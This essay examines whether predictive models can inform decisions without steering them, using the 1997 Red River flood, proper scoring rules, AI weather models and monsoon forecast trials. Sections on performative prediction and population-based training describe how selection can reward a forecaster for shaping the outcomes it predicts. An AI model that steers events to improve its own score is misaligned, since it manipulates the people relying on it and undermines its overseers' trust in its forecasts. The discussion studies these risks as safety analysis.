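# Whether purely predictive models can inform human decisions without steering them

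## What it means to predict without steering

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that turns what people know about a case into an estimate of something they don't know yet, such as how high a river will rise or whether a borrower will repay. Engineers build some of these models only to match data. People still act on the estimates, which raises the question of whether such a model can inform a decision without anyone or anything having shaped the model to push the decision one way. Economists argued over a version of this question in the 1920s. It has returned with artificial intelligence, partly because of a proposed safe design called the oracle. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an oracle as a system that makes forecasts about the world but does not pursue goals on its own.

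In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river. The National Weather Service (1998) later put the damage on the American side of the border at about $4 billion, nearly all of it in and around the two towns. In late February it had published an outlook for East Grand Forks that predicted a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if the normal amount did. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. "We relied on that prediction," the mayor of East Grand Forks, Lynn Stauss, recalled in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). His town had protected itself to 49 feet, but the river crested near 54 feet.

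The trouble came partly from the hydrology, because the curve that converts a river's flow into a height was wrong near record levels, and partly from how people read the outlook. Its higher figure was roughly a median. The river reached or passed the higher figure in six of the twelve outlooks for the same spot from 1980 through 1997. The National Weather Service found that many readers instead took 47.5 and 49 feet as a minimum and a maximum. Then, from 14 April, forecasters raised the figure from 50 feet to 54 in small steps, and crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to save anything else.

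Published forecasts hardly affected the height of the water, but they did affect the damage and how money was spent. The Army Corps of Engineers used the February outlook to justify $8 million of early spending on flood defence.

Whether anyone selected the forecast for its effect is a separate question. A hydrologist who expects 49 feet but publishes 52 to get people moving has selected the number for its effect. This can be very hard to tell from outside. According to the National Weather Service's chronology, the river model indicated on 3 April that the peak might fall well below 49 feet, and forecasters were "reluctant to lower the guidance". The chronology gives no reason. The forecasters may have distrusted the model, in which case keeping 49 was a judgment about the river, or they may have feared that a lower number would send the sandbaggers home, in which case they kept it for its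 effect.

Who sets a goal is a separate question from whether someone chooses a forecast to serve it. Mayors and army engineers, not the hydrologists, decided how high the levees should go and which neighbourhoods to give up. If a patient asks her doctor to frighten her out of smoking and he agrees, the goal is hers, but he still chooses his words for their effect.

*Influence* is any effect a forecast has on the world. *Steering* is influence that arises because someone or something selected the forecast, or the model that made it, for its effect on outcomes. The 49-foot outlook had enormous influence, but whether it involved any steering depends on how the number came to be 49, not on the size of its effect.

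### Two objectives

A *predictor* is a model trained only to match data, and its output is a forecast or a probability. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Dube, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) describes one for rivers without gauges. According to Scimex's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*, it was trained on 5,680 existing gauges to predict daily streamflow. The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026) describes a similar system for Dublin, developed from a decade of city council data, that is intended to give alerts up to 21 hours before severe weather.

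The objective in training a predictor looks like this:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is what people knew on the $i$-th past occasion (rainfall, snow on the ground), $y_i$ is what the gauge then showed, and $n$ is the number of such pairs. The model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is its forecast for that occasion. The *loss* $\ell$ measures how far the forecast is from $y_i$. "Arg min" selects the setting of $\theta$ with the smallest average loss, and $\hat\theta$ denotes that setting.

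Squared error is a common loss. If a river reaches 54 feet, a forecast of 49 has a loss of 25 and a forecast of 50 has a loss of 16. A forecast of 59 would also have a loss of 25, although it would lead a town to waste sandbags, whereas the town would lose houses if it relied on the forecast of 49.

Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average. The dataset is fixed before training begins, so no setting of $\theta$ can change the gauge readings $y_i$. A setting that would have alarmed a mayor into building higher does not score better for it, because the sum does not include the mayor's response.

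A *planner* is a system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. Its objective is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{y} P\big(y \mid do(a)\big)\, U(y)$$

where $A$ is the set of available actions, $a$ is one of them, $y$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(y \mid do(a))$ is the probability of outcome $y$ if the planner takes action $a$, and $U(y)$ is a number for how good that outcome is. The chosen action $a^*$ has the best expected result. Nothing stops the actions in $A$ from being forecasts. A planner whose actions are forecasts publishes whichever number does the most good by the measure $U$, true or not.

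In the planner's formula, unlike the predictor's, the action changes the probabilities of the outcomes and $U$ ranks the outcomes, which means that somebody had to supply a ranking. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that once predictions affect outcomes, people can also write a loss to encourage favourable outcomes. Minimising a loss of that kind is planning, even if the formula is labelled as prediction.

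Whether a predictor steers does not depend on what it predicts. It can forecast what planning agents will do, including the lies they will tell. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting the behaviour of agents from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. An honest predictor might forecast how a town will react to the predictor's own published output. That forecast is still a claim about the town, as long as nothing selected it for the reaction it would cause.

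People usually combine prediction with steering by having a model make the predictions and choosing the actions themselves. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a river will top its levee. A flood would cost $100 million, and another row of sandbags, which would certainly hold, costs $2 million. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $5 million, so the council buys the sandbags. The model supplied only the probability, which the council combined with its own set of possible actions $A$ and utility function $U$.

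The planner needs $P(y \mid do(a))$, but a predictor fitted to old records estimates what happens when people go on behaving as they did in those records. *From algorithms to action* makes this point about medicine. A model of patient outcomes assumes that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions, so its accuracy does not show that it is useful for choosing a treatment. The problem matters little for predicting the height of a river, which rises much the same whatever the council does, but it does matter for predicting flood *damage*, which depends more on the council's actions.

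### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities, and it isn't obvious how to measure the gap between "70%" and an event that either happens or doesn't. A careless choice of measure rewards exaggeration. For example, the penalty might be the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the river tops the levee and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 100%, she expects only 0.30, so she minimizes her expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

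The meteorologist Glenn Brier dealt with this in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, credits him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His answer was to square the distance. Write $p$ for the reported probability and $q$ for the forecaster's real belief. Her expected penalty is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

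On the right-hand side, the term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on her report, while the other term grows as her report moves away from her belief. The values for a belief of 70% are as follows.

| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| **70%** | **0.09** | **0.49** | **0.21** |
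| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The forecaster does best by reporting the probability she believes, whatever it is. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, shows that the expected penalty has a single minimum of $q(1-q)$, reached when the reported probability $p$ equals the believed probability $q$.

A *proper scoring rule* scores probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If every other report has a strictly worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is widely used because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train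 large language models. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on language models that forecast events, treats proper scoring rules as both the way to grade a forecast and the signal to train on.

The guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. In the calculation above, $q$ stayed at 70% in every row. But if the event is street flooding, and publishing a forecast of 90% leads a thousand people to put out sandbags, then $q$ depends on $p$. The report can then change $q(1-q)$, the part of the penalty that was previously fixed, so the table no longer shows which report scores best.

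(There is also an assumption about attitudes to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) works through an analyst whose quadratic payment is 93.75 if a project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, provided that she reports her true belief. The average is 81.25. By reporting 50% she gets 75 for sure, and a sufficiently cautious person takes the 75. This matters for paying human experts. It matters less for a model in training, since the procedure minimises the average loss and has no taste for safety.)

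### How an output gets back to its model

While a model trains on a fixed dataset, the effects of its forecasts cannot feed back into it. Once the model is in use, such feedback can occur through at least four routes.

The most direct way a prediction can influence an outcome is by changing what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default, charges him more interest, and so helps to bring about the default. They add that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction, which fits the Red River case, where the sandbags changed the damage far more than the crest. So far this is only influence, because the forecast has changed the world but not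 the model.

When the model's owners retrain it, they fit it again on data collected while the earlier version was in use. The bank's new records include the default that the interest rate it set helped to cause, and they leave out everyone the bank turned away. Each round of training still minimises the gap between the model's predictions and a fixed dataset, but the earlier version's predictions helped to shape that dataset.

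A subtler way back is the choice of which model to keep. Imagine an agency that tries two flood models in two valleys for a year and keeps the one with the smaller errors. One model's forecasts happen to prompt dam operators to hold the river steady, and a steady river is easy to forecast. That model wins. Nobody wanted a model that manages dam operators, and neither model had any signal about them in training, but the agency has selected one partly for its effect on the river. By the definition above, that is steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the general case as a sum:

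$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\big]$$

Risk is expected loss, $\varphi$ is the model now in use, $\theta$ is a candidate to replace it, and $D(\cdot)$ is the distribution of data that arises when a given model is in use. The first term on the right measures how well the candidate fits the data that arise under the current model, and improvement in this term is called learning. The bracket measures how much the candidate raises or lowers its own risk by changing the data, and improvement in this term is called steering. If the agency trains on the first term alone, any gain from steering is accidental. If it chooses among candidates by their results after a year of use, it is selecting on the sum of both terms.

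This choice can be automated. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Even if the later effects of a learner's predictions play no part in its own training, they still affect which learners are copied, because the outer procedure compares results after those effects have occurred.

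Finally, predictions can affect later predictions by changing what people decide to study. After the failed flood forecast of 1997, MPR News reported, surveyors mapped the entire bed of the Red River and the network gained 20 more gauges. Later flood models could use measurements that the failure had helped bring about. The connection is tighter for systems that forecast science itself. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, examines models that predict upcoming discoveries and recommend what to pursue, and argues that they can steer research as well as predict it. He observes that their training data contain only research that somebody carried out and published. If nobody follows up an idea because a model ranked it low, there will be no record that could correct the ranking.

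### Where the views part

People who think prediction and decision can be kept apart point to weather forecasting, where forecasters supply the probabilities and users bring their own goals. Some philosophers of science object that value judgments enter every forecast before any user sees it. Others argue that forecasts about people change what they forecast, though a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have reacted, may exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) accepts that public forecasts can be calibrated even when they shape events, but notes that a forecaster can score even better by steering those events. Bengio and colleagues reply with consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a model for what its deployed predictions cause. The disagreements are over whether the outcome responds to the forecast,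 where values come in, and what exactly the training procedure selects for. The main one is over whether a predictor that had no stake in outcomes when it was trained still has none after its outputs are fed back to it as data or affect which data people collect.

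## Weather forecasting, where prediction and decision are kept apart

The strongest case for keeping forecast and decision apart starts from the fact that forecasters and their readers know different things. A weather service knows a great deal about the atmosphere but very little about what a farmer, a ferry company or a hospital stands to lose. Those readers know what they could lose but can't predict a storm's path themselves. A single honest probability lets each of them make a decision based on their own potential losses. A forecaster who exaggerated a storm to protect the farmer would make the ferry company cancel sailings unnecessarily. Forecasts also don't change a storm's course, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing by trying to influence people's decisions.

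Outsiders have to guess at human forecasters' motives, as in Grand Forks. Machine-learned weather models are easier to inspect because their makers publish the training data and the loss that training minimised.

### Training on old weather

For decades the big forecasting centres used supercomputers to solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and water, working forward in time from the latest observations. A machine-learned model replaces most of that with a rule fitted to past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one such model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AIFS Single, the version that makes one forecast at a time.

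The training data come mostly from a *reanalysis* called ERA5. Measurements from stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF ran one physics model over past decades, corrected it with the observations from each moment, and stored the result as a complete record of the atmosphere on a global grid. For AIFS Single, the grid points are about a quarter of a degree apart. The record includes temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and conditions at the surface.

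In the first phase of training, the model receives the atmosphere at some moment between 1979 and 2022 and the atmosphere six hours earlier. It outputs a guess at the atmosphere six hours later. The loss is a weighted squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,(\hat{x}_j - x_j)^2$$

Each $j$ is one quantity at one place and height, $\hat{x}_j$ is the model's value for it, $x_j$ is the value in the archive, and $w_j$ is a weight. The engineers set the weights by trial and error so that most quantities contribute about equally to $L$. An optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters to lower $L$ in each of 260,000 steps, using 16 moments from the archive per step.

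A model that forecasts well at six hours can still go wrong at three days, because longer forecasts feed each output back in as the next input and small errors grow. The second phase therefore trains the model on such chains, called *rollouts*, which lengthen from one step to twelve, or 72 hours. The data for this phase are ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, the estimates of the atmosphere's state that its daily forecasts start from. This feedback happens only inside the computer, and even after twelve steps the loss compares the result with what the atmosphere did on a date years ago.

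The full training takes about three days. A ten-day forecast then takes about two and a half minutes on a single chip.

Training a model to minimise squared error can favour blurred forecasts. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 mm for one town and none for the other has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 400 + 400 = 800 if it is wrong, which averages 400. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200, so training favours it, although it describes weather that will not happen. Moldovan and colleagues found this pattern in AIFS Single, which forecasts too few falls of more than 10 mm and too few skies that are completely clear or completely overcast.

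An *ensemble* deals with this by making many forecasts from the same starting time, each of them a possible course for the weather. If 15 of 50 members have the storm crossing a town, the forecast probability is 30%. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe ECMWF's ensemble version, which ECMWF trained with a loss based on the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used the same score for a Google DeepMind model called FGN:

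$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\, dz$$

If the quantity is temperature, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that it will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the temperature that occurred. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$, and 0 otherwise. For any single $z$, the squared term is the Brier penalty for forecasting whether the temperature will be at most $z$. The integral adds up these penalties over all values of $z$. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is strictly proper.

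In training, both centres draw just two members at a time. For members $x_1$ and $x_2$, the estimate that Alet and colleagues use comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

The penalty is zero when the outcome falls between the two members. When both lie on the same side of the outcome, the penalty is the distance to the nearer one. Widely scattered members can still incur a large penalty. They often straddle the outcome, but because the model draws them independently, they also often land on the same side of it, and then even the nearer one can be far off.

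The ensemble members differ because the network takes random numbers as input. In FGN, each member gets 32 new random numbers at every time step. Google DeepMind also trained four copies of the model separately and took 14 members from each, for an ensemble of 56.

### Skill in 2025 and 2026

Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS Single gains 12 to 24 hours of lead time over ECMWF's physics model in medium-range forecasts. At the upper end, its six-day forecast is about as good as the physics model's five-day one. It can also handle some weather unlike anything in its training data. The snowstorm that hit the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 broke records at several stations, and AIFS forecast it ten days ahead, earlier than the physics model did.

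ECMWF put the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble in the upper air. The physics ensemble was still better for wind near the ground. When a storm dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in a day in April 2025, both ensembles forecast too little, and AIFS ENS was further off. ECMWF replaced both AIFS models with a second version on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version's errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than the physics model's.

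The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, followed in December 2025 with its own AI weather models. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the single-forecast model, AIGFS, is a Google DeepMind model that NOAA fine-tuned. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the new AI ensemble extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over the older physics-based ensemble. A hybrid that pools members from both ensembles does better than either alone, so the physics model still improves the forecast.

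Alet and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's FGN, offered as WeatherNext 2, with its predecessor, GenCast. FGN had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, on 99.9% of targets, with an average improvement of 6.5%. When forecasting tropical cyclone tracks three to five and a half days ahead, it was about as accurate as GenCast was with one day less lead time. In August 2026 Google DeepMind released WeatherNext 3, which makes a new forecast every hour and, according to Google, is also trained directly on weather station readings.

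Most of these figures come from the organisations that built the models. The US National Hurricane Center provided an outside check by comparing forecasts with the storms of the 2025 Atlantic season. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* reports that Google DeepMind's system "slightly outperformed" the centre's own official track forecasts between 12 and 72 hours ahead.

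### Why accuracy gives no reason to steer a storm

A planner's action changes the probabilities of the outcomes, but publishing a forecast of a hurricane's track does not. If $f$ is any forecast and $y$ is the track, then

$$P(y \mid do(f)) = P(y)$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's risk into a learning term and a steering term. The distribution of storm tracks is the same whichever forecasting model is used, so the steering term is zero, and the only way to lower the risk is to fit the weather better.

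This holds even when people choose between models by their results in use, as the imaginary flood agency did. If the National Hurricane Center had picked the best model of 2025 by its track errors, no model could have won by making the storms easier to forecast, because evacuations don't change a hurricane's path. Before release, Google DeepMind discarded a training run that produced unstable forecasts for 2022 and trained a replacement. That choice, too, was based on how forecasts compared with weather already on record.

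A million people driving inland do disturb the air, and in a chaotic atmosphere a small disturbance can alter the weather weeks later. But nobody can calculate which way, so there is no pattern for training or selection to reward. Deliberate weather modification could create such a pattern. If a government seeded clouds whenever the forecast was dry, and the seeding worked, dry forecasts would lead to more rain.

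Models can affect the record of the weather more easily than the weather itself. An analysis blends observations with a physics model's output, so changing the physics model changes the apparent state of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues found that when ECMWF upgraded its physics system, the first version of AIFS, started from the new analyses, made errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger, even though the atmosphere itself had not changed. They fixed most of this by training further on samples of the new analyses. If a centre someday used a machine-learned model to fill gaps in the same analyses it scored the model against, the model's errors could enter the record and make the model look better than it was. Scoring the model against station and balloon readings guards against this, and ECMWF already does so for AIFS.

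The argument covers the model's number, but people decide what warnings the public receives. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes the company's public site for experimental forecasts, which directs users to their national weather service for official warnings. At the National Hurricane Center, forecasters tested the new models with partners before using them as guidance, according to a National Weather Service interview with the centre's science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett. A forecaster who receives a 30% probability that hasn't been shaded can still word the warning to persuade people to act. Using a predictor doesn't remove that discretion, but it keeps the original number on file to compare with the warning.

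### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists and economists have a standard way to describe what a reader does with a probability. A user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event. If the event comes and the user has not paid, the user suffers a loss $L$. Protection is assumed to prevent the whole loss. With a probability $p$ of the event, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so a user who wants the lowest average cost should protect when

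$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A grower who can cover a crop for 20, and would lose 100 if a storm hit it uncovered, should cover it when the chance of a storm is above 20%. A ferry company would also lose 100 if its ferries sailed in a storm, but cancelling the sailings costs it 60, so its threshold is 60%.

| Chance of a storm | Average cost of doing nothing | Grower (protection costs 20) | Ferry company (protection costs 60) |
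|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | does nothing | does nothing |
| 30% | 30 | covers the crop | sails |
| 70% | 70 | covers the crop | cancels |

At 30%, the grower and the ferry company are right to make opposite choices. If a worried forecaster reported 65% instead, the grower would do the same thing, but the ferry company would spend 60 to avoid an average loss of 30. A yes-or-no warning has a related problem, because somebody has to decide how likely a storm must be before the warning goes out, and any level they pick will suit only some users' costs.

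Alet and colleagues used this model to measure what a forecast is worth. Their *relative economic value* is 0 for a user who knows only how often the event usually happens and 1 for a user with a perfect forecast. Suppose storms come on 10 days in 100. If the grower knows only that, she never covers the crop and loses 1,000 over the 100 days. With a perfect forecast, she would cover it on the 10 stormy days and pay 200. Suppose instead that she has a real forecast, which gives a 50% chance of a storm on 12 days, 6 of which turn out stormy, and about 5% on the other 88, 4 of which do. She pays 240 to cover the crop 12 times and loses 400 in the other 4 storms, 640 in all. The forecast has saved her 360 of a possible 800, a value of 0.45. For the ferry company the value is 0, because the forecast probability never gets above 60% and the company never changes its plans.

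On this measure, FGN did better than GenCast at forecasting cyclone tracks up to five days ahead, at almost all cost-loss ratios where either model was useful. The gain was largest for users whose protection costs little compared with the loss.

The cost-loss model also has a neat connection to the way these models train. Write $t$ for a user's threshold $C/L$, and measure costs as a fraction of $L$. A user who reads the forecast $p$ pays $t$ if $p$ is above $t$. Otherwise the user pays $y$, which is 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't. Now average over a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1:

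$$\int_0^p t\,dt + \int_p^1 y\,dt \;=\; \frac{p^2}{2} + y(1-p) \;=\; \frac{(p-y)^2}{2} + \frac{y}{2}$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the other is half the Brier penalty. So a forecaster who lowers the Brier penalty lowers the population's total expense, without needing to know who is in it. Since the CRPS adds up Brier penalties over every level of temperature or wind, training a model on it helps users with every threshold at every level. This is probably the best argument that training for accuracy is already training for usefulness. But it assumes an even spread of thresholds, which is a choice, and real users' thresholds may well cluster at the low end.

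### What farmers did with monsoon forecasts

The cost-loss model describes what a sensible user would do, but experiments are needed to test whether people change their plans and gain by it. Some of the best evidence comes from Telangana in southern India, where the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. The rains start at very different times from year to year, and farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know when the rains will come.

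Burlig, Jina and colleagues, in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. One group, with 497 households in 100 villages, received a forecast of when the monsoon would start. Another received index insurance, which pays out according to a weather measurement and not the farmer's own losses, and the third received neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that the forecast, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, comes about 40 days before the rains and was right about 73% of the time in tests on the past fifty years.

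The same forecast can be good news to a farmer who expected the rains late and bad news to a neighbour who expected them early. Farmers who got good news cultivated more land, used more inputs such as seed and fertiliser and, in some cases, made larger profits. Another version of *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* reports that those who got bad news substantially cut the land they planted and some of their spending on inputs. Forecasts therefore moved farmers in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs, as one would expect if they were using the forecasts as information. A campaign to get them to plant more, or less, would have pushed them all the same way. Insurance looked more like a push in one direction. According to the University of Chicago, it encouraged optimistic farmers to invest more but did not guide them to smarter choices.

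The trial is evidence of how people use a good forecast, whatever kind of model made it. In 2025, the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, up to four weeks before the rain. The forecasts combined two machine-learned models, ECMWF's AIFS and NeuralGCM, with 125 years of historical data, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). The forecasts correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall on its way north.

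Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) puts the cost of sending forecasts at under half a US cent per farmer. It also cites randomised trials in which farmers adjusted to accurate forecasts, with benefits of up to $141 per farmer as they shared the information with one another. Multiplying $141 by 38 million would not give the total benefit, because $141 is the top of a range and 38 million is the number of farmers who were sent a forecast, not the number who changed a decision. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of farmers surveyed by phone in an earlier, smaller round found the information useful for planting decisions, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a trial.

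The senders had used focus groups and A/B tests, in which different people receive different wordings, to make the messages easier to understand. If they had instead chosen the wording that led the most farmers to delay sowing, they would have been steering the farmers, even with the same forecast.

In 2026 the India Meteorological Department adopted the method itself. According to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026), its forecasts give probabilities of monsoon onset up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 local blocks across 15 states and one union territory. They are updated every Wednesday and have a model error of four days. Telangana is adding an advisory service with text, voice notes and images, which a research group will evaluate, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory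 for farmers*.

The 2026 season also showed why the error matters. In mid-May the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, on the south-west coast, by 26 May, five days ahead of the usual date (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*), but it came late. This was the department's national forecast, separate from the local ones. A farmer who would be ruined by sowing too early needs to know how likely the rains are to be late, and a forecast that gives only a single date does not include that probability.

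### Where people are part of the outcome

Telling 38 million farmers when the monsoon will start doesn't change the date, but it may change the price of rice. In a trial with 250 villages, farmers who plant more after a favorable forecast hardly affect the market. If millions do so, the harvest could grow enough to lower the price that made planting worthwhile. A forecast of the harvest or the price could therefore change the outcome it predicts.

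In electricity, too, forecasts can affect some of the things they predict but not others. Moldovan and colleagues added sunlight at the ground and wind at 100 metres to AIFS because renewable energy companies need them. A forecast doesn't change the sunlight or wind, but it can change demand for power. A published warning of a shortage may lead factories and households to delay using power, which may prevent the shortage.

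Scoring forecasts by their errors can mislead when they predict casualties. Suppose a model correctly forecasts the temperature in a heatwave and predicts 100 deaths, but the city opens cooling centres and 40 people die. The death forecast was off by 60 because people acted on it. If the city then compares models by their errors, it may drop this one in favour of a model whose forecasts nobody acted on. One way to avoid this is to publish the temperature as a forecast and the deaths as a scenario projection, for instance 100 deaths if the city does nothing and 40 if it opens the centres. The city can then score only the projection whose condition came true.

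Traffic can complicate the user's decision without making the weather forecast any less sound. Suppose a hurricane has a 30% chance of hitting a town, and a household that stays would lose 100 if the hurricane hit. A household that leaves loses 20 on clear roads and 60 in a jam, so its threshold for leaving is a 20% chance of a hit if few others leave and 60% if many do. At 30%, it should leave only if most of its neighbours stay, and they are all reading the same forecast. No household can therefore work out its threshold from its own losses alone. It also needs a forecast of the traffic, and publishing one would change the traffic.

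## The argument that every forecast contains value judgments

A grower and a ferry company can make opposite decisions from the same 30% chance of a storm, but someone must first estimate that chance. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can do so before judging which mistakes would matter most.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments as scientists, and not only as citizens, because the scientific method requires them. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A laboratory should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxin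 than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner set aside two easier arguments, that scientists have prejudices and that they choose which problems to study, because a critic can answer that good method keeps prejudice out and that the choice of problem comes before the science starts.

Statisticians make this decision openly when they choose a significance level, which sets how often they are willing to accept an effect that isn't there. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and says there is nothing sacred about them.

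Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance requires value judgments and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Suppose tests give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician wants to vaccinate a child with it, and a vet wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would deny the monkey a vaccine that was good enough for it. The scientist should report the probability, and the physician and the vet should each decide whether to use the vaccine. The cost-loss model assumes the same division of labour.

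Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of $p$ is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his view does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability.

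Jeffrey's answer suits a trained model quite well, since a network can output 0.3 without anybody accepting a hypothesis. But whoever decides that the network is accurate enough to release accepts the hypothesis that its probabilities are reliable enough to act on. An agency should test a model of dam failures harder than a model of pollen, because errors about dams can do more harm. The agency therefore still faces Rudner's question about how much evidence is enough when it decides whether to release the model.

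### Choices that come before the probability

Philosophers once hoped to confine values to the discovery of ideas and to justify those ideas by reason and evidence alone. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, holds that values could not be kept out of justification either. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) summarises one of her examples, research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in animals. A lax significance level detects more effects, some of them false, and leads to regulation that costs industry money, while a strict one misses real effects and leaves the public exposed. The level also changes the apparent relation between dose and cancer, which can affect whether researchers choose a model in which small doses are harmless or one in which any dose adds some risk. Toxicologists make these choices before they can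 report a probability.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç think the argument fails. In the dioxin case, the studies were too small to tell the two models apart, and larger studies cost more. They argue that if evidence cannot settle a scientific question, bringing in social values doesn't settle it either, and that disagreements about social values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence. That seems right about how science finds out what is true, but it is less helpful to a toxicologist who has to advise a regulator this year with the studies she has.

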